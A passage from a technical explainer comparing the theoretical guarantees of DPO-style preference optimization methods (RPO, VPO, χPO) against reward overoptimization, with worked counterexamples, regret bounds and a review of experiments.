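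The added push also opposes the displacement that Razin and colleagues described, in which a DPO step on one-token answers can favour an unrelated third token. The supervised term moves the model's internal vector along the chosen token's vector minus the average of all token vectors, where the average is weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. If a third token has absorbed most of the probability, that average is close to the third token's vector, so the added step leads away from the third token and back towards the chosen one. With η = 0.005, however, this step is weak until s is small.

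### The three-response example again

In the example with responses a, b and c, the only comparison is a win for a over b. If the baseline is the chosen response, the RPO loss is

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β) − ηβ log π(a).

| Policy (a, b, c) | DPO loss | −log π(a) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| All weight on a (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
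| Half on a, half on c (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Nearly all weight on c (0.01, 0, 0.99) | 0 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

For any positive η, the last three policies no longer tie, and RPO has a single minimum, at the best policy.

If training can adjust the probability of each response separately, a response that appears in no comparison has exactly its baseline probability at the minimum of the RPO loss. The DPO loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of compared responses, so scaling all of those probabilities by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The likelihood term alone therefore determines how much probability the remaining responses get, and its optimum matches the baseline. Here, imitating the chosen response gives c a probability of zero. If the baseline were the reference policy instead, c would keep its probability of 0.1. For small η, b would fall almost to zero,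 a would rise to about 0.9, and the average true reward would be 0.9.

RPO does not protect against an unlucky label. Given the true rewards, b has a 38% chance of winning the comparison. If b had won, RPO would put all the weight on it, giving a reward of 0.5, which is lower than the reference policy's. A larger η would not help, because the baseline would consist of b alone.

### The step that needs convexity

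The proof has difficulty with neural networks because a network cannot adjust each response separately, so its behaviour depends on which policies it can represent. Swapping "max-min" for "min-max" can raise a problem's optimal value and change its solution. Liu and colleagues rule this out with a minimax theorem, published by Ky Fan in 1953, that has two main conditions. The first is that the objective must be concave in the policy. This holds because average reward is linear in π and subtracting the KL penalty makes the objective concave. The second is that the objective must be "convex-like" in the reward function. For any two reward functions and any weighting of them, the class must contain a third function under which the objective is no higher than the weighted average of its values under the first two, and the same third function must work for every policy.

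A class that contains every weighted average of its members satisfies this condition, because L(r) is convex. For implicit rewards, the equal average of two members corresponds to the geometric mean of their policies, which is √(π₁π₂) normalized over all possible responses. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent this policy. Huang and colleagues say that the convexity conditions do not hold in practice for large language models.

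Liu and colleagues give two examples of convex classes: linear rewards and Lipschitz functions. Linear rewards require fixed features, the same limitation as in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm. Lipschitz functions, whose values can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, are a rich enough class to be interesting, but the theorem guarantees little for them. For Lipschitz functions of d variables, log M grows roughly like n^d at the precision the theorem requires, so √(log M/n) does not shrink as n grows. A coarser approximation would give a better rate, but it would still be extremely slow when d is large.

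Approximate convexity could be enough, though the tolerance is small. Let G be the amount by which the swap raises the optimal value. Liu and colleagues' argument can be extended to show that the KL divergence of the max-min policy from the RPO policy is at most G/(ηβ). By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds a difference in averages by a KL divergence, the swap then adds at most R√(G/(2ηβ)) to the regret. In the theorem, ηβ shrinks like 1/n, so G would have to shrink faster than 1/n to guarantee that the added regret vanishes.

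### Two reward functions that break the guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove that the swap can do damage. Their counterexample has a class of only two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, so it does not contain their average. The two prompts are equally likely and have the same four possible responses. The functions agree on the first prompt and differ on the second, and r₁ is the true reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Prompt 1, both functions | Prompt 2, r₁ (true) | Prompt 2, r₂ |
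|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 1/2 | ζ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| y₁ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward ζ = log 2/(2 log n) is small. The dataset has n pairs drawn from the reference policy, which is also the baseline. The comparator always answers y₀. It assigns any response at most twice the probability that the reference policy does, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should easily achieve regret of order 1/√n against it.

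Each of the 2n responses in the data has a 1/n chance of being y₁ or y₂. The chance that neither appears is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is at least 6% and approaches 13.5% for large n. When neither appears, the comparisons cannot distinguish r₁ from r₂. The likelihood term cannot distinguish them either, because the optimal policies for the two functions differ only by swapping the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ on the second prompt, and these two responses are equally likely under the baseline. Imitating the chosen responses in the dataset would leave the same tie, because they include neither y₁ nor y₂. So the optimal policy for the wrong function, r₂, can minimize the loss.

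What happens next depends on β, and every value causes some regret.

- If β is at most 1/(2 log n), the policy for r₂ is at least as likely to give the worthless y₂ as the safe y₀ on the second prompt. Its overall regret is at least 1/16, however large n is.
- If β is at least 1/(2 log n), the KL penalty holds the policy too close to the reference. On the first prompt it gives y₀ no more than two thirds of the time, and the overall regret is at least log 2/(16 log n).

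The second figure is small, about 0.005 for n = 10,000, but it shrinks very slowly. Halving 1/log n requires squaring the amount of data, while halving 1/√n requires only four times as much. The RPO theorem's setting, β = 1/√n, falls in the first range for all but small datasets. For n = 10,000, β is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.054.

The proof assumes that ties go to the wrong function, but the tie is not essential. Suppose r₂ gave y₂ a reward of 0.99 instead of 1. Its predicted improvement over the baseline would then be slightly smaller than r₁'s. When the data contain neither y₁ nor y₂, any positive weight on the likelihood term would give r₂ a strictly lower loss than r₁.

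### What the counterexample refutes

The original max-min algorithm succeeds on this problem with the same two reward functions. A policy that relies on y₂ scores badly under r₁, and one that relies on y₁ scores badly under r₂. When the data contain neither response, the highest-scoring policy is the one that is optimal for the average of r₁ and r₂. On the second prompt, y₀, y₁ and y₂ all have an average reward of 1/2, so this policy mostly gives y₀, which is by far the most common of the three under the reference policy.

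With n = 10 and β = 0.1, this policy gives y₀ 83% of the time on the second prompt and earns an average true reward of 0.498 there, compared with 0.5 for the comparator. The policy for r₂ gives y₂ 94% of the time and earns 0.03. After the swap, the search must choose a single reward function before computing the policy, and each of the two available functions greatly overestimates the reward of one rare response. If the class also contained their average, RPO would select it and return the same policy as the max-min algorithm.

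The counterexample therefore refutes the specific claim that DPO+SFT has a single-policy guarantee for general classes of reward functions. Huang and colleagues go further than the proof when they conclude that "DPO+SFT is insufficient to mitigate overoptimization." The max-min algorithm keeps its guarantee for general classes, although nobody can run it on a language model. RPO keeps its guarantee for convex classes, and Barla and colleagues list it that way in their comparison.

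The construction also changes with n: the two critical responses become rarer as the dataset grows, so that a fixed share of datasets always miss them. In any single fixed problem of this kind, enough data would eventually include both responses and expose r₂ as wrong. Huang and colleagues say as much about the second range of β, where they do not claim that regret persists forever. (Rashidinejad and colleagues' bandit for the greedy rule has the same structure, with a new problem for each dataset size.)

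It is hard to judge how closely a real network resembles this example. A network can represent far more than two reward functions, and some of them may be close enough to the missing average. But it also extrapolates to responses it has not seen, in ways that nobody has characterized well enough to check the convexity condition. The counterexample does not show how often such failures occur in language models or whether the supervised term is useful in practice. Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which RPO did better than DPO on most benchmarks, have to be judged separately from the proof.

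### Optimistic training needs no swap

The same term with the opposite sign has a guarantee that does not require convexity. Xie and colleagues study online training, in which the model's new responses receive preference labels. In each round, their method, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), collects a preference label comparing a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, then minimizes the DPO loss plus a multiple of the log-likelihood of the reference policy's responses. The added term lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference policy, which leads the model to try others.

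The theorem covers general policy classes. It assumes that the class contains the optimal policy and that the log-ratios of policy to reference are bounded. The number of rounds needed also depends on how widely the policies in the class differ from one another.

Huang and colleagues call the contrast surprising, but one possible explanation is the order of optimization. A pessimistic learner maximizes over policies and minimizes over reward functions, and swapping these two steps can change the result. An optimistic learner maximizes over both, so the order does not affect the result.

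Online data also correct mistakes. In the counterexample, an online learner that believed r₂ would start answering the second prompt with y₂. It would expect y₂ to beat y₀ 62% of the time, but y₂ would win only 38% of the time. Enough of these comparisons would rule out r₂, but an offline learner never gets them.

RPO is easier to optimize than XPO, however. With linear rewards, RPO's loss is convex in the reward parameters, so gradient descent can find its minimum. Xie and colleagues point out that XPO's optimistic term makes its objective non-convex even in that case. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) uses the term with one sign for offline data and the opposite sign for online data.

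## What does value-incentivized preference optimization add?

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) derives the same offline loss as RPO, but starts from reward modelling instead of a max-min problem. Its method, VPO, fits a reward function to the comparisons and penalizes functions under which a policy could achieve a high reward. Flipping the sign of the penalty gives a method for online training.

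### Penalizing the best attainable value

Ordinary reward modelling picks the function r that minimizes ℓ(r), the negative log-likelihood of the preference labels. VPO also considers the best KL-regularized value that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward:

J*(r) = max over π of { average of r under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

It then chooses r by minimizing

- ℓ(r) + α · J*(r) for offline data,
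- ℓ(r) − α · J*(r) for online data,

and returns the policy that is optimal for that r. The parameter α sets the strength of the extra term.

In control theory, Kumar and Becker (1982) biased a maximum-likelihood estimate towards models with high attainable value, so that a controller would try promising actions. Cen and colleagues apply this idea to preference data in the online version and reverse the bias in the offline version.

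The three-response example, in which the only comparison is a win for a over b, shows the effect of the sign. Consider two candidate reward functions, with β = 0.1. The first, r₁, is the true reward, and the second, r₂, overrates c by 3. (Both are shifted to average zero under the reference policy.)

| Reward function | a | b | c | Best attainable value | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
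| r₁ | 0.325 | −0.175 | −0.675 | 0.25 | a, 99.3% of the time |
| r₂ | 0.025 | −0.475 | 2.025 | 1.79 | c, almost always |

Both functions put a ahead of b by 0.5, so they fit the comparison equally well. The pessimistic sign selects r₁ and the optimistic sign selects r₂. Choosing r₂ offline would be a serious mistake because c is the worst response, but it could be useful online, where the learner can try c and find out that it is bad.

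### From the reward function to a loss for the policy

VPO considers only reward functions whose average is zero under a fixed calibration distribution, π_cal. Without this restriction, lowering every reward equally would reduce J* and leave ℓ unchanged. The baseline in RPO prevents the same problem.

This convention also makes J* easy to compute.

1. For the policy π_r that is optimal for r, the quantity r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt.
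2. J*(r) is the average of that quantity over responses drawn from π_r. Since it does not depend on the response, its average over responses drawn from π_cal is the same.
3. Under π_cal, r averages zero, which leaves

   J*(r) = −β · (average of log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π_cal).

Every policy is optimal for some reward function with a calibrated average of zero, so training can search over policies directly. ℓ(r) becomes the sum of the DPO losses over the N preference pairs, and the full loss is

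L_VPO = (sum of DPO losses) ∓ αβ · (average of log π(y|x) over responses drawn from π_cal),

with the minus sign offline and the plus sign online.

The offline VPO loss is the RPO loss multiplied by N, with π_cal as the baseline policy and α/N in place of η. RPO subtracts the baseline's average reward, and VPO achieves the same effect by setting that average to zero. Penalizing J* therefore raises the likelihood of π_cal's responses, as in RPO, and rewarding J* lowers it.

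Up to a constant, the average of log π over π_cal is −KL(π_cal ‖ π), so the offline loss pulls the policy towards π_cal and the online loss pushes it away. If π_cal is the reference policy, the offline term is the KL penalty from RLHF with its arguments swapped. This term averages over the reference policy's responses, so training does not have to sample from the current model.

### The offline theorem

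Cen and colleagues prove their offline guarantee for linear rewards, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), with known features φ. The feature vectors have length at most 1, and the true and fitted weights have length at most C. Write φ(π) for a policy's average feature vector, and measure a vector u by

‖u‖ = √( uᵀ (Σ + I/N)⁻¹ u ),

where Σ is the matrix from Zhu and colleagues' algorithm. This length is large when u points in a direction that the data rarely test. With α = √N, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the learned policy π̂ against the optimal policy π* is at most a constant times

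[ ( e^C (√(d + log(1/δ)) + κ_D) + C ) · ‖φ(π*)‖ + e^C κ_D² + C κ_D + 1 ] / √N,

where d is the number of features and

κ_D = ‖φ(π̂) − φ(π_cal)‖.

Regret here is a shortfall in KL-regularized value, not in reward alone.

Later papers disagree about what kind of guarantee this is. Huang and colleagues describe it as similar to Liu and colleagues' single-policy result, but restricted to linearly parameterized policies. Barla and colleagues say VPO's guarantee still includes an all-policy term, and they point to κ_D.

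The theorem as printed supports Barla and colleagues. Its first part contains ‖φ(π*)‖, which depends only on the comparator, but κ_D depends on how well the data cover the learned policy π̂, which is unknown before training. The proof bounds κ_D by 2/√(λ_min + 1/N), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, so a guarantee in advance requires the data to cover every feature direction. If even one direction is uncovered, λ_min is zero and the bound on κ_D is 2√N, so the term κ_D²/√N can grow with the size of the dataset. Although κ_D measures the coverage of one policy, not the maximum over all policies, it gives no better guarantee in advance unless something else restricts π̂.

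### The method is better than its theorem

Much of this dependence on κ_D comes from a sign error in the proof. One step bounds the amount by which the fitted reward r̂ overrates π̂. Because r̂ minimizes ℓ(r) + αJ(r, π̂), where J(r, π) is the KL-regularized value of π under r, this amount is at most

(ℓ(r_true) − ℓ(r̂))/α.

The printed proof has the two losses in the wrong order. When the order is corrected, their difference is at most the gap between the true reward's loss and the lowest attainable loss. This gap is of order d + log(1/δ) regardless of coverage, so the κ_D² and Cκ_D terms disappear.

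The κ_D that multiplies ‖φ(π*)‖ survives this correction, but an argument like Liu and colleagues' removes it as well. Combining the inequalities before bounding each part gives

regret ≤ [J(r_true, π*) − J(r̂, π*)] + [ℓ(r_true) − ℓ(r̂)]/α.

Suppose r̂ has a root-mean-square error of Δ on the compared pairs. The first bracket is then at most about Δ · ‖φ(π*) − φ(π_cal)‖. The second falls in proportion to NΔ², apart from sampling noise. With α = √N, the best trade-off between the two limits the regret to the order of

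( ‖φ(π*) − φ(π_cal)‖² + d + log(1/δ) ) / √N,

times a factor exponential in C. The coverage of π̂ does not appear, so this is a single-policy guarantee.

Huang and colleagues' description is therefore right about the method, and Barla and colleagues' is right about the published theorem. The loss also helps explain the repaired guarantee. For linear rewards, setting the gradient to zero shows that the learned policy has the same average feature value as π_cal in any feature direction the comparisons do not test, so it cannot drift where the data would not reveal a mistake. The argument needs the convexity that linear rewards provide, so it does not extend the guarantee to neural networks.

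### Offline experiments

Cen and colleagues first tested the pessimistic version on a synthetic problem with one prompt and ten possible responses, whose rewards they drew at random. VPO's regret, averaged over ten runs, was consistently lower than the regret from acting on the maximum-likelihood reward, and both methods improved with more data.

Their language-model test used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each training question, they paired the correct answer with each wrong one, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Flan-T5-XL to reply with a single letter. The baselines were DPO and IPO, a related method that avoids the Bradley-Terry model. They trained for 3,000 steps and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps.

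This experiment does track quality over training. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. VPO also did better than both baselines on all three models, by a wider margin on the larger ones. Cen and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't tabulate them, so the exact gains are hard to state.

The result is encouraging but weak evidence that pessimism was responsible. The calibration distribution consisted of the correct answers, so the extra term was ordinary supervised training on the correct letter. The comparison had no baseline trained only on those answers, and such a baseline might also have held steady. The researchers also chose α = 1 after trying values from 0.01 to 10. If their code averaged both parts of the loss over the data, as is common, their α is 200 times the η of 0.005 in Liu and colleagues' main experiments. At the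 start of training, the push towards the correct answer would then be three times as strong as the push away from the wrong one.

The task is also far from the setting where overoptimization is hardest to prevent. Each question has only a few answer options, and the training comparisons include all of them, so DPO's decline on new questions could be overfitting to the training questions. Open-ended answers would be a stronger test, because almost every possible response is missing from the data.

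### Exploring with the opposite sign

In each online round, VPO draws two responses from the current policy, obtains a preference label, and minimizes the optimistic loss on all the labels so far. For linear rewards with bounded weights, Cen and colleagues prove that the total regret over T rounds is at most of order

e^(2C + C/β) · √(κdT),

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref for any response. The average regret per round thus shrinks like 1/√T, as it does for standard bandit algorithms that observe numerical rewards. But the exponential factor is enormous when β is small. With C = 1 and β = 0.1 it is about 163,000, and the bound on average regret drops below 1 only after roughly 26 billion times κd rounds.

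The three-response example suggests where the factor comes from. Once the optimistic learner selects r₂, its policy outputs c almost every time. Both responses are then c in all but about one in 50 million new pairs, and comparing c with itself cannot show that r₂ is wrong.

XPO, which Xie and colleagues developed at the same time, avoids this problem because it compares each new response with one from the reference policy. In the example, the reference policy's response would be a or b nine times out of ten. Under r₂, c should beat a 88% of the time, but it would win only 27% of the time, so these comparisons would soon reveal the mistake. XPO's regret bound has no factor exponential in 1/β. Xie and colleagues also prove that the optimistic term can be necessary. They study online DPO, which repeatedly trains on labels for its own new responses, and construct a two-response problem where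 it has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 short of the best attainable value for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01.

The gains from optimism in the 2024–25 experiments were small. Cen and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as both annotator and judge. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's early on but ended higher. They also trained Zephyr-7B-SFT for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. VPO finished with a length-controlled win rate of 22.15% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 22.19% for iterative DPO, and scored 7.61 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.46. In both experiments, π_cal was the distribution of rejected responses collected during training. The theorem requires π_cal to be fixed in advance, and DPO already lowers the likelihood of rejected responses, so these runs are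 not a clean test of the theory.

Xie and colleagues compared XPO with iterative DPO over three rounds on a Llama-3-8B model. XPO scored 29.35% to DPO's 27.33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 27.2% to 24.9% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. They caution that rerunning with a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 to 4 points, more than either gain.

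## Why replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty?

RPO and VPO keep the KL penalty and add a term to the loss. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes the penalty itself. This takes one line of code, which replaces DPO's logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. The resulting single-policy guarantee does not depend on convexity, which the RPO and VPO proofs rely on and which neural networks are not known to satisfy. The guarantee still requires preference pairs sampled from the reference policy and a limit on how large the implicit rewards can get.

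### A penalty that keeps up with the error

The chi-squared divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · average of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)² over responses drawn from π_ref.

Expanding the square gives

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ (C^π − 1),

where C^π is the coverage coefficient with π_ref as the source of the data. A chi-squared penalty is therefore a penalty on poor coverage. A root-mean-square reward error of ε on the data can, as before, become an average error of √(C^π) · ε on π's own responses, and the penalty grows faster than this error does.

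The KL penalty can be too small to offset errors in the learned reward function, because the KL divergence is never larger than log C^π. Suppose ε and β are both 0.01 and a policy has a coverage coefficient of 10,000. The learned reward function could overrate that policy by 1 on average. The KL penalty would be at most about 0.09, so the policy would still look attractive. The chi-squared penalty would be 50, which is more than enough to offset the error.

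The KL and chi-squared penalties differ in how they treat large values of the ratio z = π/π_ref. Both are f-divergences, which average a convex function f(z) over the reference policy's responses. For KL, f(z) = z log z, whose second derivative is 1/z, so the marginal penalty for increasing a response's probability rises more slowly as the ratio grows. For chi-squared, the second derivative is always 1, so the marginal penalty rises at a constant rate. The two penalties nearly agree close to the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which adds a chi-squared term to a DPO variant that uses ratings, observes that the difference between them stays small when the policy class excludes large deviations from the reference.

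Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion, but they mainly study data with numerical rewards and measure the shortfall in the penalized objective instead of in reward alone. They prove that under a KL penalty, the data needed must grow in proportion to the optimal policy's coverage coefficient (here the largest ratio, not the average). Their algorithm for that case also has to subtract an explicit uncertainty penalty from each reward estimate. When the second derivative of f stays above a positive constant, it is enough to fit a reward function and optimize it. The data needed for a shortfall of s are then of order 1/(βs), regardless of coverage.

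Coverage matters again when policies are judged by reward alone, because the penalized objective subtracts about βC/2 from a comparator's reward for its distance from the reference policy. Keeping this penalty below s requires β to be around s/C, so 1/(βs) becomes C/s². Huang and colleagues obtain the same dependence on coverage for χPO.

### Turning the penalty into a loss

DPO works because one can read a reward function off a policy. The same trick is available for other f-divergences. At the optimum of a penalized objective, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so r(x, y) − βf′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must be the same for every response that has positive probability. Calling that common value Z(x) gives

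r(x, y) = β f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + Z(x).

For KL, f′(z) = log z + 1, and this is the identity behind DPO.

The identity fails with a pure chi-squared penalty because the penalty's derivative, z − 1, is finite at z = 0, so the optimal policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero. In the three-response example, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives a all the probability and b and c none, so nobody could tell from the policy that b is better than c.

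Huang and colleagues fix this by keeping a KL term alongside the chi-squared one. The derivative of KL falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero, so the optimal policy never drops a response completely. The mixed penalty has f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, and its derivative is the function that gives χPO its loss:

φ(z) = z + log z.

The KL term is there only to make the derivation work. With φ(z) = z + γ log z, the theorem holds for any positive γ up to 1.

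Substituting the new identity into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z(x), as in DPO. Write z_w and z_l for the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss for one pair is

L_χPO = −log σ( clip[ βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ] ).

The clip function limits values to the range from −2R to 2R. True rewards lie between 0 and R, so the difference between two of them never exceeds R in size, and clipping does not exclude the true difference. Training needs the same four log-probabilities as DPO and no sampling from the policy.

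Inside the clipping range, each pair moves the model in the direction

βs · [ (1 + z_w) ∇log π(y_w|x) − (1 + z_l) ∇log π(y_l|x) ],

where s is again the weight that is largest when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round. If both responses have become much less likely than they were under the reference policy, this is DPO's update. If the chosen response has become much more likely, a further rise in its log-probability adds far more implicit reward than it would in DPO, so a smaller rise is enough to fit the label. Take β = 0.1 and a predicted preference of 73%, with the rejected response at its reference probability. DPO has to make the chosen response about 22,000 times as likely as before. χPO has to make it 8.8 times as likely.

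χPO can also fit that label from the other side, by leaving the chosen response alone and making the rejected one about 8,000 times less likely. Nothing in the new link function discourages this, so the penalty restrains increases in probability far more than decreases.

### How far a probability can rise

The cap on increases follows from φ. Under the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, φ(z) differs between two responses by at most R/β. Because probabilities add up to one, some response always has a ratio z of 1 or less, and its φ(z) is at most 1. So φ(z) is at most 1 + R/β for every response. Since z is no larger than φ(z) when z exceeds 1, z is also at most 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty, the limit is e^(R/β).

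| β (with R = 1) | Largest ratio, mixed penalty | Largest ratio, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,026 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

The limits in the other direction are similar for the two penalties: a response can become less likely by a factor of around e^(R/β).

Suppose the fitted reward function wrongly gives the top reward to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty allows DPO to multiply that response's probability by up to about 485 million, so DPO can produce it almost every time. χPO can multiply it by at most 21, so the response appears at most 21 times in a million.

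### A rare response with the wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-prompt problem, using the second prompt of their counterexample to DPO+SFT. Suppose again that the data contain neither of the rare responses, y₁ and y₂, and that the fitted model has the wrong one of the two reward functions. DPO and χPO then start from the same mistaken rewards and differ only in the penalty. The table gives the exact policies for n = 10 and β = 0.1.

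| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.723 |
| y₁ | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| y₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.937 | 0.259 |
| y₃ | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.03 | 0.36 |

χPO's probabilities add up to one when the constant Z is about 0.318. The ratio z for y₂ then solves z + log z = (1 − 0.318)/0.1, which gives z ≈ 5.17.

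Against a comparator that always answers y₀ and earns 0.5, DPO's regret is 0.47 and χPO's is 0.14. DPO does much worse than the reference policy, which earns 0.30, while χPO does better. χPO avoids DPO's loss only by putting less weight on y₂, a response that was rare to begin with, and not by identifying it as worthless.

The example also reproduces the falling likelihoods that many researchers have seen in DPO training. Only y₀ and y₃ appear in the data, and DPO makes both less likely. The wrong reward function leads it to move probability to a response outside the data. χPO raises the probability of y₀ from 0.50 to 0.72.

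Comparing the two methods at β = 0.1 somewhat favors χPO, because DPO does better here with a stronger penalty. DPO's lowest regret is 0.16, at β = 0.56, compared with 0.13 for χPO, at β of about 0.14. The relative gap is wider with more data and correspondingly rarer responses. For n = 10,000, DPO's lowest regret is about 0.010, at β = 0.11. With β = 0.01, χPO has a regret of 0.001 and gives y₂ only 0.2% of the probability, while DPO with the same β gives y₂ nearly all of it.

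On this prompt alone, DPO's regret at the best β still shrinks like 1/√n. Huang and colleagues' stronger claim, that no β gives DPO a comparable rate, depends on the counterexample's other prompt, where a large β increases regret. With both prompts and n = 10,000, DPO's lowest regret is about 0.013, while χPO's regret at β = 0.01 is 0.0025.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem makes four assumptions.

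- Both responses in each of the n pairs are independent draws from the reference policy.
- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
- The policy class contains the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
- For every policy in the class, the implicit reward βφ(π/π_ref) differs by at most V between any two responses to the same prompt.

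Let M be the number of policies in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the learned policy against any comparator π* is at most a constant times

V e^(2R) · √(C^π* log(M/δ)/n) + β C^π* + V² e^(4R) · log(M/δ)/(βn).

The first term is the reward function's error on the comparator's responses. The second is the bias from keeping the policy near the reference policy, and it grows with β. The third is the remaining overoptimization, which shrinks as β grows. No term depends on how well the data cover the learned policy.

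If β is tuned to a particular comparator, all three terms are of order √(C^π*/n). Developers cannot tune β exactly because they do not know C^π*, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from the data. Setting β proportional to 1/√n gives a regret of order C^π*/√n against every comparator at once, which matches the scaling of RPO's bound. χPO is more general than RPO because it allows a class as irregular as the two-function class in the example, provided the class contains the right policy.

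As with RPO, the theorem describes how the bound scales but gives no useful number for a real run. With R = 1, V = 2, C^π* = 2, δ = 0.05, a class of 1,000 policies and 60,000 pairs, the tuned bound is about 18, although regret cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about two billion pairs.

χPO's guarantee also doesn't take into account features that responses share. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm could choose a response that appeared in no comparison, because other comparisons had tested its features. Huang and colleagues write that their techniques do not appear able to give guarantees based on coverage measures that use this shared structure.

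The assumption about where the pairs come from matters more for χPO than for RPO, because the ratio π/π_ref measures coverage only if the reference policy generated the data. Suppose the reference policy gives some response 10% probability, but the models that produced the dataset never generated it. With β = 0.1, χPO caps the ratio at 11, so the trained policy could put all its probability on that response with no evidence about its quality. Barla and colleagues credit χPO with a guarantee for non-convex classes but point out that UltraFeedback violates this assumption, since its responses came from a pool of models that included GPT-4. Replacing π_ref with π_data would require those models' probabilities, whereas RPO needs only samples.

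The Bradley-Terry assumption also can't simply be dropped. Without it, there may be no best response, only a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a single-policy guarantee for finding such a policy. They construct two problems in which the reference policy never produces one of the responses, d. Response a never loses in the first problem, and response b never loses in the second. The problems differ only in how the other responses fare against d, so no method can tell them apart, however much data it has, and any method does badly on at least one. A self-play version of χPO has a weaker guarantee for this setting, which requires the data to cover a strong reply to every policy.

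*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bradley-Terry setting but allows some labels to be corrupted, or randomized to protect annotators' privacy. It uses χPO's link function but replaces the log loss with a squared loss on the predicted probability.

### Where the penalty cancels the error

The proof has three steps before the chi-squared penalty makes any difference.

1. Minimizing the χPO loss is maximum likelihood over the implicit rewards r̂ = βφ(π/π_ref). Standard results then bound the root-mean-square error ε of the learned r̂ on pairs drawn from the reference policy, and ε² shrinks like 1/n.
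2. The learned policy π̂ is optimal for the mixed penalized objective with r̂ as the reward. This holds because r̂ − βφ(π̂/π_ref) is zero for every response, which is the condition for a maximum, and the objective is concave.
3. Under r̂, therefore, π̂ scores at least as high as the comparator. Its regret is at most the amount by which the penalized score underrates π*, plus the amount by which it overrates π̂.

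Step 2 serves the same purpose as exchanging "max" and "min" did for RPO. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, regardless of which other policies are in the class, so the argument doesn't need convexity.

The same three steps apply to DPO with the KL penalty. The difference appears when one bounds the overrating of π̂. Leaving aside factors of V and R, the error in π̂'s average reward is at most √(C^π̂) · ε, and the score subtracts a chi-squared penalty of about βC^π̂/2. The overrating is thus at most

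√(C^π̂) · ε − βC^π̂/2 ≤ ε²/(2β).

The right-hand side does not contain C^π̂ because the penalty outgrows the possible error, however well or badly the learned policy is covered. For DPO, the subtracted term is β times a KL divergence, and it may be no larger than β log C^π̂. The error term grows like the square root of C^π̂, which is faster than the logarithm, so the bound again depends on the coverage of π̂.

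The comparator's reward may be underestimated by √(C^π*) · ε, and the penalty lowers its score further by an amount of order βC^π*. Both effects can widen the gap between the comparator and the learned policy, and they give the first two terms of the theorem.

The printed proof has a small error here. It merges the comparator's two penalties using the inequality KL ≤ D_χ², which *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* also states, but this inequality can fail. In the three-response example, the policy that puts all its weight on response a has a KL divergence of 0.80 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.61. Huang and colleagues correctly state earlier in their paper that KL never exceeds twice the chi-squared divergence, so fixing the error changes only a constant.

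### Does the bounded-reward assumption make the problem trivial?

The limit V on implicit rewards seems too strong. By the argument that produced the cap of 1 + R/β, it keeps the ratios of every policy in the class below 1 + V/β. The reference policy then covers every policy the learner could output, so an all-policy guarantee would seem to be good enough. Huang and colleagues raise this objection and give three answers.

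First, the limit does not, in principle, exclude the policy the learner is looking for, the optimum under the mixed penalty. That policy satisfies the limit with V = R, so it would remain in the class even if one deleted every policy that violates the limit with V = 2R.

Second, KL regularization has no comparable class. The KL-optimal policy can have ratios as large as e^(R/β), so any class that contains it must allow ratios that large. DPO could avoid them with a large β, but its bias would then be too high.

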